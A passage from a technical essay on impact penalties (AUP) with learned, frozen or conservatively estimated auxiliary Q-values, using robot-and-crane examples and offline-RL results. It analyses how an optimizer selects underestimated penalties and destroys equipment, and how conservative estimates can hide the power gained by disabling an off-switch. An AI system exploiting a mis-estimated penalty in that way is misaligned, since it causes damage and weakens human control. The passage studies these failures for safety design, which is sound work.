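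If the robot stays beside the belt and does nothing, though, it never incurs a penalty, because the no-op has none and the broken vase becomes part of the baseline once it has fallen. Just before the fall, lifting the vase off the belt would incur a penalty of 10, because doing nothing would let it break.

Simulating further no-ops, as Turner and colleagues did for the off-switch, captures some of this damage, but they compare the two futures only at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every later step, using a weighted value

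$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ further no-ops and $V$ is the auxiliary value. Suppose γ is 0.97, and the vase on the belt keeps its value of 10 for two steps before it breaks. Its weighted value is 0.03 × (10 + 9.7), or about 0.6, while a vase left on its shelf has a weighted value of 10. The robot then incurs a penalty of 9.4 at the moment it puts the vase on the belt.

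The SafeLife agent does not simulate these futures, so its penalty depends on the Q-network having learned how an early disturbance ends.

### Three ways to get steel

To get steel for the assembly line, the robot can fetch it from the store along the main aisle, cut up the crane, or go out to the yard through a side door it has never opened. Each option earns a task reward of 1. The totals in the table are this reward minus λ = 0.1 times the penalty for the whole route.

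| Source of steel | Correct penalty | Learned penalty | Correct total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Crane | 12 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Yard | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A planner that uses the learned totals cuts up the crane. The learned total for this is 0.95, but with the correct penalty it is −0.2, which is worse than doing nothing. The planner also rejects the best option, the yard. The network's penalty is exactly right for the one route it was trained on, but the planner still chooses badly because the penalty is too low for the crane and too high for the yard.

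The planner picks the route with the highest total, which can be high because the route is harmless or because the network has underestimated its penalty. The robot can therefore take an underpenalized route without intending to escape the penalty. Maximization selects underestimates of the penalty here, just as it selects overestimates of reward in ordinary Q-learning.

The effect grows with the number of routes. Suppose many unexplored routes all have a correct penalty of 12, and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The lowest learned penalty among ten such routes is about 7.4 on average, and among a hundred it is about 4.5. A planner that searches more widely therefore finds routes that appear safer, even though they are all equally harmful.

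Increasing λ can make the problem worse. The learned total for the store route is negative above λ = 0.5, and the total for the yard route turns negative at an even lower λ. But the learned total for cutting up the crane stays positive until λ reaches 2. Between 0.5 and 2, the robot therefore cuts up the crane, because the most destructive route is the only one with a higher learned total than doing nothing.

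A designer who checked the training log would not see the problem either. The average recorded penalty would be 0.5 per route, which looks better than the 2 the robot would have incurred by using the store.

### Why new experience doesn't correct the penalty

In ordinary online learning, an agent corrects an overestimate by acting on it. If the robot's auxiliary network kept learning accurately from new experience, the learned penalty for cutting up the crane would rise from 0.5 towards 12, and the robot would go back to using the store.

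A frozen network never makes this correction. Suppose the robot trains in a simulator that restores the crane before each episode. Every time the robot cuts the beam, the program computes the penalty from the same frozen values and gets 0.5 again. The penalized policy's estimate of the route's total settles at 0.95, which is correct for the reward the program gives it. More practice therefore makes the robot destroy the crane more consistently. Although the robot learns its task online, the auxiliary network's problem is offline, because none of the new experience changes its values.

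Continued learning would correct underestimated penalties more readily than overestimated ones. Once the robot had learned the correct penalty for the crane, the store route would have the highest learned total, at 0.8. The yard would still appear to be worth only 0.1, so a robot that always took the apparently best route would never open the side door and discover the mistake. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on agents that plan with learned values, shows the same problem in a small graph with two end states. The agent plans one step ahead using wrong values for both, goes to one and never visits the other, so the unvisited state's value stays wrong. This asymmetry is fairly reassuring for AUP because the remaining errors make the robot too cautious.

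The drawback is that the robot has to do the damage to learn about it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but in a real factory it would mean wrecking a crane. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that with AUP, the agent can still make expensive mistakes during training, because AUP influences only the policy the agent learns.

A single visit may not be enough either. After cutting up the crane, the robot goes on building the assembly line and never tries to stack crates without the crane, so the new data show what the hall looks like but provide little information about how many crates the robot could still stack. The auxiliary network would have to estimate this number from another policy's behaviour, as the offline agent had to in the concurrent experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues.

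Broader exploration during training helps somewhat. *Dream-MPC* (2026) examines TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a model of its environment and can plan with it. When the agent trained without its planner, it greatly underestimated values and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with the planner, which samples many random action sequences, partly reduced the errors. An AUP agent could benefit from this only if its auxiliary network were still learning.

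### What a perfect model leaves uncorrected

A robot with a perfect model of the factory could predict what would happen if it cut the beam, but like the gridworld planner, it would still rely on learned values to estimate how many crates it could stack afterwards. Simulating more steps before using those values can increase the error in these estimates, because the simulation may end in states further from the training data.

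The robot could instead use the model to simulate the auxiliary goal itself. It would add up the auxiliary rewards from $H$ simulated steps and use a learned value only for what comes after:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^H Q(s_H,a_H)$$

Here $r_j$ is the auxiliary reward at step $j$, and $Q(s_H,a_H)$ is the learned value at the end of the simulation, weighted by $\gamma^H$. At γ = 0.97, this weight is 74% after 10 steps and 1% after 150. At the gridworlds' γ = 0.996, it is still 55% after 150 steps and takes about 1,150 steps to fall to 1%. The simulated robot also needs a good policy for stacking crates in a hall without a crane, which the auxiliary policy never learned to do. If it acts badly there, the sum will underestimate what the robot could attain, even with a perfect model and a long simulation.

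Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use this sum to explain why long simulations can reduce overestimation in offline learning. Their agent stops simulating when its model becomes too uncertain. On twelve datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score was 80.1 with the most permissive cutoff, which often allowed hundreds of steps, and 22.5 with the strictest. The agents with short simulations failed because they relied heavily on learned end values that were much too high. Longer simulations don't always help this much. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gains from simulating further diminished even with perfect dynamics, which suggests that model errors were not the only limit.

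*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence that a perfect model is not enough. The methods it studies learn a model from a fixed dataset, then train an agent on short simulated sequences, called rollouts, that start from recorded states. Researchers kept the rollouts short because a model's errors accumulate, and they blamed those errors for the remaining failures. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, performance fell on eight of the nine datasets they tested.

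On one dataset for Hopper, the one-legged robot, the score dropped from 112.6 to 6.1, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. On one dataset for a two-legged walking robot, it dropped from 87.7 to 7.2. But on a dataset for Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, it dropped only from 74.6 to 72.2.

The problem arises at the states where rollouts stop. Suppose every rollout lasts five steps, and some state takes at least five steps to reach from any recorded state. A rollout can only reach that state on its last step, so the agent never simulates an action from it. The learning program uses the state's value in the target for the previous step but never updates the value itself. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach states*. If the value is too high, bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states, and maximization steers the policy towards the overvalued state.

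On one walking dataset, the value estimates exceeded 10 billion. Exaggerated rewards in the learned model couldn't explain this, because the average reward was about 4 per step in both the learned model and the true environment. Earlier methods had partly avoided the problem by accident, because they penalized the agent wherever the learned model was uncertain. Those places tended to be far from the dataset, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely. The true model has no uncertainty, so using it removed this protection.

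Sims and colleagues then reproduced the failure with an agent moving around a plane. Training rollouts lasted 10 steps and full episodes lasted 30. Performance improved at first, but the policy gradually began to aim for edge-of-reach states, whose values training had not corrected. By the end, it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary one of these states. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states over training, solved the problem.

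An AUP planner with a perfect model has the same weakness, because it relies on end values that its training may never have corrected. But the comparison with Sims and colleagues' experiments is limited. Their agent overrates reward, and the error grows because training keeps copying it into other estimates. A frozen auxiliary network is no longer training, so its errors can't grow this way.

The SafeLife penalty also can't fall below zero, which is already the penalty for doing nothing, so underestimating it can't by itself make an unfamiliar place attractive. An underestimated penalty can only fail to deter the robot from a route that already earns task reward. The robot therefore has no reason to go to an arbitrary corner of the factory, as the agent on the plane did. But its failure may be harder to notice, because it could finish the assembly line on schedule with a low recorded penalty.

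### When errors keep the policy near its data

Errors in the penalty can also discourage the robot from leaving familiar territory, as they did with the yard. If the differential errors in an unfamiliar part of the factory have a standard deviation of 1, noise alone reduces the robot's reward by about 0.08 per action at λ = 0.1. Over twenty steps, the discounted loss is about 1.2 at γ = 0.97, more than the task reward of 1. A long trip through unfamiliar states is worthwhile only if the errors along the way are unusually small or mostly shared.

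Cutting the beam takes only one step, so underestimating the penalty once can be enough to permit it. The crane might still be safe if the network's errors in the damaged hall produced a large penalty at every later step. But this protection would depend on how the network happened to extrapolate, and a harmless change to the hall could lead to equally large penalties.

Ni and colleagues show how strongly a penalty can discourage exploration. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of a reward, and its dataset covers only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. They trained a group of models to predict the rewards and penalized the agent where the predictions differed. These differences were about ten times as large for the option missing from the dataset. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar option, even in tests where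 the other one was better. Without the penalty, it briefly tried the other option and kept choosing it if it was better. But this penalty is designed to increase with uncertainty, whereas the AUP penalty does so only if the network's errors happen to differ between the action and the no-op.

The SafeLife results give some support to the view that the penalty mostly makes agents more cautious. If training had found a route to the task reward with a very low learned penalty, the agent should have stayed on that route as λ increased, just as the robot keeps cutting up the crane until λ reaches 2. Instead, the SafeLife agent stopped moving. This evidence is indirect, though, because the agent may not have had time to find such a route with a large λ. A stronger optimizer or longer training might find one.

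An evaluator could use a simulator to test whether errors in the penalty lead an agent into damage more often than they keep it away. The test would compare the errors on routes the policy takes with those on comparable routes it rejects. If the policy favors routes with underestimated penalties, the underestimates will be larger, on average, on the routes it takes. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the gap grows as the policy improves at its task. A small average gap could still hide a rare, very destructive action, so the evaluator should also examine the largest underestimates individually.

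## Conservative value estimates and the direction of caution

A policy that maximizes task reward minus a learned penalty tends to pick routes whose penalty the network has underestimated. In offline reinforcement learning, policies instead tend to pick actions whose reward the network has overestimated. One popular remedy is a *conservative value estimate*, which is deliberately too low where data are scarce, so that the agent avoids actions it knows little about. But the AUP penalty is a difference between two values, and lowering both can make the penalty smaller.

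### Conservative Q-learning

Ordinary training moves the value of each recorded action towards a target. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add two terms to the training loss, so that the Q-function minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

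Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and μ is a rule for choosing actions. The first term lowers the values of the actions μ chooses, the second raises the values of the actions in the data, and α sets the strength of both. Kumar and colleagues make μ favour the actions with the highest current estimates, since maximization would select those. In the switch room, for example, conservative Q-learning (CQL) would lower the network's value for the untried lever.

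For a table of values, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what each update does:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat{\pi}_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right]$$

The symbol $\hat{\pi}_\beta(a|s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. If μ chooses each of nine actions 11% of the time, the Q-value of an action that makes up half of the data in that state ends up 0.78α above its target, while the Q-value of one that makes up 1% ends up 10.1α below. An action with no data has no target to limit the decrease, so its table entry keeps falling.

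Kumar and colleagues prove that with only the first term and a large enough α, the estimate for every action in every dataset state is at or below the true value. Adding the second term makes the estimates less extreme, but the guarantee then covers only the average value of the actions the policy takes, and individual estimates can be too high. On one Hopper dataset, the predicted value of the policy was about 7 below its actual return with both terms and about 157 below with only the first. AUP uses individual Q-values, so it would need the looser bound that comes from using only the first term.

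Both theorems assume a tabular setting in which every action appears at least once in every recorded state, and neither covers states outside the dataset. Kumar and colleagues apply the extra terms only at recorded states because standard training never queries the Q-function anywhere else, but they acknowledge that the trained policy may still reach unfamiliar states. AUP queries its auxiliary Q-functions in such states, where CQL gave no protection in Duan and colleagues' roundabout experiment.

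CQL chooses actions very well. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 1% of the experience another agent recorded while learning Atari games. It scored 14,012 on Qbert and 61 on Breakout, while the better of two competing methods on each game scored 384 and 11. With 10% of the experience, its lead shrank on most games, and a competitor beat it on Seaquest by 3,937 to 3,674.

The underestimate grows as the policy departs from the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates it to the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the policy always takes an action that makes up 10% of the data, this divergence is 9. At α = 0.01 and γ = 0.97, a divergence of 9 at every step produces a total underestimate of 3. The paper also reports that CQL's scores on two simulated robots fell as the share of random behaviour in the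 data rose, presumably because the expert's actions became rarer.

Recent work, including studies by Yao and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, has moved towards less pessimism. Too much pessimism lowers the score of an agent that only seeks reward. An AUP agent would also get wrong penalties, because the size of the underestimate varies between actions.

### How low values distort the penalty

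The action that damages the crane has a true auxiliary value of 2, and the no-op has a true auxiliary value of 10. Lower bounds of 1 for both are valid, but they give a penalty of 0 instead of 8. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on judging the reliability of autonomous vehicles, warns about a similar mistake in statistics. An assumption that is cautious for one measure of reliability may not be cautious for another, and no single worst case covers every measure.

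The effect on the penalty depends on which value is too low:

| Case | True values (action, no-op) | Estimates | Correct penalty | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, both values low | 2, 10 | 1, 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Damage, action's value low | 2, 10 | 0, 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Gain in power, action's value low | 18, 10 | 10, 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmless action, no-op's value low | 10, 10 | 10, 5 | 0 | 5 |

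CQL would help in the second row. It would lower the value of cutting the crane's beam, which the robot had never tried, and so raise the penalty. It would do the same for the harmless side door to the yard, but a designer might accept that.

The third row is more worrying. If the robot has never tried to disable its off-switch, CQL lowers the estimated value of doing so, which can hide the gain in power that the penalty is meant to catch.

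The fourth row can arise whenever the auxiliary agent rarely chose the no-op. μ may still choose it fairly often, because μ weights actions by their estimated values and the no-op is usually worth about as much as an ordinary step. Suppose again that μ chooses nine actions equally, that the no-op makes up 1% of the data, and that the other eight actions share the rest equally. At α = 0.5, one update with correct targets makes the no-op's estimated value about 5.1 too low and every other action's 0.05 too high. Each harmless action then gets a false penalty of 5.1. If damaging the crane is one of those eight actions, its penalty is 2.9, lower than that of a harmless action.

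Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL widens the gap in value between actions in the data and those drawn from μ. They count this as a strength because it keeps the policy close to the data. But the AUP penalty measures a gap of this kind, so an artificially wide gap makes the penalty wrong.

The designers can easily fix part of this problem by making the auxiliary agent do nothing on a fixed share of its steps, such as one in nine. CQL would then lower the no-op's Q-value less in the states that agent visits, but the change wouldn't help in states it never visits.

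### An upper bound on the penalty

A cautious penalty should be at least as large as the true one, which requires both a lower and an upper bound on each value. Suppose the true value of every action lies between $L(s,a)$ and $U(s,a)$. If the action is worth more than the no-op, the difference is at most $U(s,a) - L(s,\varnothing)$. If it is worth less, the difference is at most $U(s,\varnothing) - L(s,a)$. So for any action other than the no-op,

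$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)| \;\le\; \max\big(U(s,a) - L(s,\varnothing),\; U(s,\varnothing) - L(s,a)\big)$$

The designer must set the no-op's penalty to zero, because the formula would otherwise penalize the agent for uncertainty when comparing the no-op with itself. With several auxiliary goals, the designer sums or averages the bounds, as in the ordinary penalty.

For the crane, suppose the bounds are [1, 4] for the damaging action and [1, 12] for the no-op. The two differences are 4 − 1 = 3 and 12 − 1 = 11, so the cautious penalty is 11, which is above the true penalty of 8. The formula also equals the distance between the midpoints of the two intervals plus half the width of each, which here is 4 + 1.5 + 5.5. The 4 is an ordinary AUP penalty calculated from the midpoints, and the remaining 7 is added because the values are uncertain.

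Standard conservative methods supply only the lower bounds. Reversing the signs of CQL's extra terms pushes estimates up, but this may not give the upper bound that AUP needs. The penalty depends on the best return that any policy could get, whereas a learned Q-function often estimates the return of one particular policy. A lower bound on that policy's return is also a lower bound on the best return, but an upper bound on its return may be below the best return, as it could be for the policy that never used the goods lift.

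When the Q-function is a table and the environment is deterministic, a designer can get both bounds from Fujimoto and colleagues' result that an untried action keeps its initial value. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, every true value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a table that starts at 0 learns lower bounds and one that starts at 1/(1 − γ) learns upper bounds. In the switch room, γ was 0.9 and the lever was the only untried action. The table that starts at 0 would give the step into the room its correct value of 3.6, and the other table would value it at 9.

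These upper bounds stay high over a wide area. At γ = 0.97, the upper bound is at least 24.6 out of a possible 33.3 wherever the robot has a known path to an untried action within ten steps. Neural networks would need to get intervals another way, such as from disagreement within an ensemble or a measure of novelty, and these methods lack the table's guarantee.

The gridworld formula needs more care because it divides by the value of the no-op. With one auxiliary goal and the same intervals as before, the ratio could be as high as 3 (if the action is worth 4 and the no-op is worth 1), while the correct ratio is 0.8. This cautious estimate grows without limit as the lower bound on the no-op's value approaches zero.

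### The price of the bound

At SafeLife's γ of 0.97, with auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, a value the agent has no information about could be anywhere from 0 to 33.3. In a completely unfamiliar state, the cautious penalty is therefore 33.3 for every action except the no-op. At the final λ of 0.1, the agent loses 3.3 each time it acts, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the exit, so it does best to stand still.

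Fairly narrow intervals can also deter the agent from harmless tasks. Consider a 20-step trip with no side effects that earns a reward of 1 on its last step, worth 0.56 at the start after discounting. A cautious penalty of $p$ on every step lowers the discounted return by about $1.5p$, so the trip is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 0.37. The agent would therefore have to know each auxiliary value to within about 0.18 in either direction, or roughly half a percent of the range.

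Lowering λ to 0.01 would cut the loss in unfamiliar states to 0.33 per step, but it would also cut the deduction for knowingly damaging the crane to 0.08. The designers can't use λ to reduce the penalty for unfamiliar states without also reducing the penalty for known damage.

Part of the excess penalty is avoidable, because the bound ignores error that the two value estimates share. Suppose the network could be wrong by 5 in either direction about how much the agent can attain overall, but by only 0.5 about the difference between a harmless step and the no-op. Separate intervals for the two values give a cautious penalty of 10, while an interval for the difference would give 0.5.

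The penalty can also be limited if the robot knows what it can undo. When it can get from the result of its action to the result of doing nothing in one step, and back again in one step, Turner and colleagues' bound for reversible moves limits the correct penalty to 1. The designer can then cap the cautious penalty at 1, even in a hall where the Q-network is useless. At λ = 0.1, an ordinary step across an unfamiliar floor would reduce the robot's reward by at most 0.1 instead of 3.3. The cap depends on the robot being right about what it can undo, and it doesn't apply where the surroundings keep changing by themselves.

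An agent that stops acting isn't always safe either, because the no-op has no penalty even when it lets a vase fall off a conveyor belt.

### Clipping the values

Clipping replaces any estimate outside the possible range with the nearest possible value. Clipping the training targets stops the runaway growth that can occur when a network's own estimates keep raising its targets.

But clipping each value before subtracting can hide a harmful action. Suppose the network overestimates both crane values by 30, giving 32 and 40. The difference is still 8 because both values have the same error. If the designer clips both estimates at 33.3, the difference falls to 1.3. If both estimates were above the limit, there would be no penalty.

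Subtracting first and then limiting the difference to 33.3 is safer. The designer can also clip the bounds $L$ and $U$ to the range of possible values without losing their guarantee, because no true value lies outside that range. Either way, the designer has to know the range of the auxiliary reward. SafeLife's reward came from an encoder whose output may have no fixed limits, so the designer might first need to squeeze it into an interval such as 0 to 1.

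### Learning the difference itself

The advantage relative to inaction, which Turner and colleagues suggested learning directly, is the signed difference inside the AUP penalty:

$$A_\varnothing(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)$$

If the data bound this difference between $l$ and $u$, the cautious penalty is the larger of $|l|$ and $|u|$. Bounding the difference directly lets errors shared by the two values cancel, which is lost when each value has its own interval.

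Training a network to estimate the difference is harder than it sounds. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, that reward cancels in the subtraction and leaves

$$A_\varnothing(s,a) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,\varnothing]\big)$$

where $V(s')$ is the attainable utility of the next state. The formula compares two next states that start from the same $s$, one after the action and one after doing nothing. A recorded step contains only one of them. An agent learning from logs would therefore need a separate prediction of what else could have happened, as well as an estimate of $V$, and both could be wrong in unfamiliar states.

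A simulator can provide the missing half by running the auxiliary policy from two copies of the state, one after the action and one after the no-op. Using the same random numbers in both copies removes some of the random variation, such as where SafeLife's spawners create cells. The result still depends on how good the auxiliary policy is.

Estimating differences more accurately in familiar states doesn't make the agent safe in unfamiliar ones. If an agent's steps mostly have little effect on an auxiliary goal, the average difference in the training data is small. A network whose output drifts towards an average on unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues observed, would then produce a small penalty where caution is needed. One possible correction is to apply CQL's approach to the size of the difference, raising $|A_\varnothing|$ for untried actions and lowering it for actions in the data.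 This would push the penalty in the cautious direction whether the action might cause a loss or a gain. No AUP experiment seems to have tested this.

### Learned costs in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning has already had to reverse the direction of conservatism and err toward high estimates of cost. Its agents collect reward while keeping some cost, such as the chance of falling over, within a limit. A network called a *cost critic* estimates the future cost of each action, and an estimate that is too low can lead to an accident.

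In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by reversing the signs of CQL's two extra terms. The failure signal is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Before each step, the agent can draw up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none of them is below the safety threshold. Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates tends to select estimates that are too low, and the deliberate overestimate helps counteract this.

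The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while task rewards stayed similar or improved. The average number of failures per episode fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. Failures still occurred when that threshold was zero, mostly early in training, when the critic was inaccurate.

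Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after each policy update. More overestimation by the critic lowers this limit, but another term grows very quickly as γ approaches 1. That term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ limits how far one update can change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the average change in the expected number of failures caused by the new policy's actions, in the state where that change is largest. At γ = 0.97 and δ = 0.01, the term is about 152 times $\epsilon_C$. The theorem therefore allows a failure probability of 1 unless $\epsilon_C$ is below 0.7% or the critic overestimates heavily, which makes the experimental results more persuasive than the guarantee.

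The critic in these experiments kept learning from the agent's own failures, which a frozen auxiliary network can't do. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) address the harder case, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They argue that simply reversing CQL doesn't work there, because it also raises the cost of familiar actions. For example, if the policy always takes an action that makes up half of the data, the reversed terms raise that action's estimated cost by α on each update, even if the data show that the action is safe. The problem is smaller for an agent that trains on its own recent behaviour, because its policy nearly matches its data.

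Xu and colleagues' method first trains a generative network on the actions in the dataset and uses it to detect unfamiliar proposed actions. It then raises the estimated cost of those actions only, aiming for 1.5 times the safety limit. They tested this on three simulated robots, where the cost was the total torque on the joints and the limit was 30. Each dataset contained 2 million steps, half from a safe policy and half from a more rewarding policy that broke the limit. The method stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two combinations of existing offline and safety methods. Its costs were sometimes well below the limit because it had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

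One of Xu and colleagues' negative results is directly relevant to AUP. In preliminary experiments, their agent maximized estimated reward minus a multiple of the inflated cost. This objective has the same form as the AUP reward, and it didn't work well. Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions had also distorted the estimates for similar familiar actions. They therefore use the cost critic only as a filter. They assign a value of zero to any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, and the exact costs of the remaining actions don't affect the choice between them.

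An AUP agent could use the cautious penalty in a similar way. It would reject actions whose upper bound exceeds a limit and subtract the ordinary learned penalty from the reward for all others. The robot would refuse to cut the beam because the bound is too high, but it wouldn't lose reward for mild uncertainty on every step along the aisle. If the bound ruled out every action except stopping, the robot would stop, and a person could decide what it should do.

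*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises estimated costs and also lowers the estimated rewards of unsafe and unfamiliar actions below those of safe ones, because some highly rewarding actions may still have poor cost estimates. AUP has a similar weakness. At λ = 0.1, even the correct penalty of 8 for damaging the crane deducts only 0.8, which an overestimated task reward could easily outweigh.

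These methods are encouraging precedents, but cost is easier to learn than the AUP penalty. The agent observes a cost when it occurs, so the critic can train on real measurements, whereas no sensor measures how much attainable utility an action has destroyed. Only underestimating cost is dangerous, so a higher estimate is always more cautious. But raising both auxiliary values for the damaged crane, from 2 and 10 to valid upper bounds of 12 and 12, would bring the AUP penalty back to zero.

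### Learning many goals from one dataset

AUP may need thirty auxiliary Q-functions, whereas most conservative methods learn one. The closest match to AUP's case is zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns from a dataset with no rewards and can then produce a policy for any reward function without further training. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) combine this approach with CQL.

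Their method estimates the *successor measure*, the expected discounted time the agent will spend in each future state after taking an action. Multiplying each state's time by its reward and summing over states gives a Q-value. In a large environment, two networks approximate the successor measure. The forward network $F$ takes the current state, an action and a vector $z$ that describes the goal, and the backward network $B$ takes a possible future state. The product of their outputs estimates how much time the agent will spend in that future state. For a new reward function, the program averages $r(s)B(s)$ over sample states to get $z$, and the Q-value is approximately $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

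One pair of networks could therefore supply all thirty auxiliary Q-functions, and adding another goal would need no new training, unlike in SafeLife. But the Q-functions would also share errors. If the model wrongly predicts where the lever leads, every auxiliary value that depends on that prediction will be wrong, and averaging over thirty goals won't remove the error.

Jeen and colleagues found that the standard version overestimates the value of untried actions, and does so more with smaller and less varied datasets. They tried two main remedies. One applies CQL's extra terms to Q-values for many randomly chosen goals at once. The other lowers the predicted time spent in future states, so that an action with unknown consequences doesn't appear to lead to any particular state.

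On datasets of 100,000 steps, covering 17 tasks in four simulated environments, the standard method scored 99 overall. Lowering the predicted visits raised this to 136, and lowering the values raised it to 148. The second score was 20% higher than that of ordinary CQL, which had trained on each task's rewards separately. On the full datasets the benefit was small, with scores of 267 and 271 compared with 256 for the standard method. On narrower datasets for two simulated robots, both changes did much better than the standard method but worse than ordinary CQL.

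Another variant chose its goals only from states in the dataset and scored just 108, probably because those goals covered the later tasks poorly. AUP's designers choose the auxiliary reward functions themselves, so they could apply the conservative terms to exactly those functions instead of guessing which goals will matter.

Both remedies push values down, so they would distort the AUP penalty in the same ways as CQL. If the dataset rarely shows the no-op, that action may appear to lead to no future states. But the successor measure also suggests a way to get an upper bound. In an environment that never ends, the agent's discounted time across all states must add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 33.3 at γ = 0.97. Suppose the model gives valid lower bounds on the discounted time in each state, and these add up to 30. The agent could spend the remaining 3.3 in any state. If the highest auxiliary reward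 is 1, adding 3.3 to the lower bound on any auxiliary value gives an upper bound on the same policy's return. One model would then provide both ends of the interval, but the upper bound doesn't cover what a better policy could achieve, and nobody seems to have tested whether the learned predictions are reliable enough.

The reported scores measure how well the resulting policies performed, not how accurately the model estimated differences between actions. Correcting such a model later may also be difficult. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2025) reports that no tested method consistently improved on its initial performance after 250,000 steps of new experience. Models trained first on a poor dataset and then on a better one did no better than models trained on the better dataset from scratch. If auxiliary Q-functions behave the same way, designers who later collect data from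 the penalized policy's route might have to retrain the Q-functions from scratch.

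## Restricting the policy to familiar states and estimating uncertainty

Conservative methods change the estimated values of actions an agent has never tried, while other offline methods try to avoid relying on those values. They restrict the agent to the kinds of actions in its data, measure how unfamiliar a situation is, or train the agent to return to familiar states. In AUP, a designer could restrict the auxiliary Q-functions to learning only from recorded actions, or restrict the penalized policy to states where the auxiliary Q-functions are accurate.

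### Batch-constrained Q-learning

In batch-constrained Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues still build the target from the best action in the next state, but they consider only actions that the dataset, or batch, $\mathcal{B}$ contains for that state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

In the switch room, the guess of 10 for the untried lever raised the target for entering the room to 9. The batch-constrained target excludes the lever and uses the best recorded action, worth 4, which gives the correct value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

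When actions are continuous, a proposed action will almost never match a recorded one exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues' neural version, BCQ, therefore looks for similar actions:

1. A generative network, trained on the dataset, proposes several actions that resemble those recorded in similar states.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal slightly towards a higher estimated value.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value.

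With one proposal and no adjustment, the agent imitates its data. With unlimited proposals and adjustments of any size, the method approaches ordinary Q-learning.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their outputs. For each proposed action, the target uses

$$w\,\min(Q_1,Q_2) + (1-w)\,\max(Q_1,Q_2)$$

If the two networks output 4 and 10 and the lower value has weight $w = 0.75$, the result is 5.5 instead of the average of 7. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so giving the lower value more weight steers the agent towards familiar states.

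Fujimoto and colleagues repeated their three offline experiments with BCQ and added a fourth, which used 100,000 steps from an expert that chose 30% of its actions at random and added noise to the rest. Only BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy in all four experiments, though plain imitation did better than BCQ on the clean expert data. BCQ's value estimates also stayed stable, unlike those of the standard methods.

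SafeLife has only nine actions, so a simpler version would suit it. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a network $G$ to predict how often the data-collecting policy takes each action. The agent then considers only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{G(a|s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a|s)} > \tau$$

They set τ to 0.3. If the most common action in a state has a probability of 60%, any other action needs more than 18% to qualify.

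They tested this version on nine Atari games, using 10 million steps from a partly trained agent. It beat every other offline method on every game, but on most games it only matched the data-collecting agent with exploration noise switched off. They describe this result as closer to robust imitation than to true offline learning. One competing method often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged downwards. Such underestimates would distort an AUP penalty as much as overestimates would.

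### One dataset for every auxiliary goal

BCQ is attractive for AUP mainly because its guarantee covers every reward function. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a learner can evaluate a policy without extrapolation error for all reward functions if and only if the policy uses only state-action pairs in the dataset. When outcomes are random, the dataset's frequencies must match the true probabilities for every state-action pair the policy visits, which may require unlimited data.

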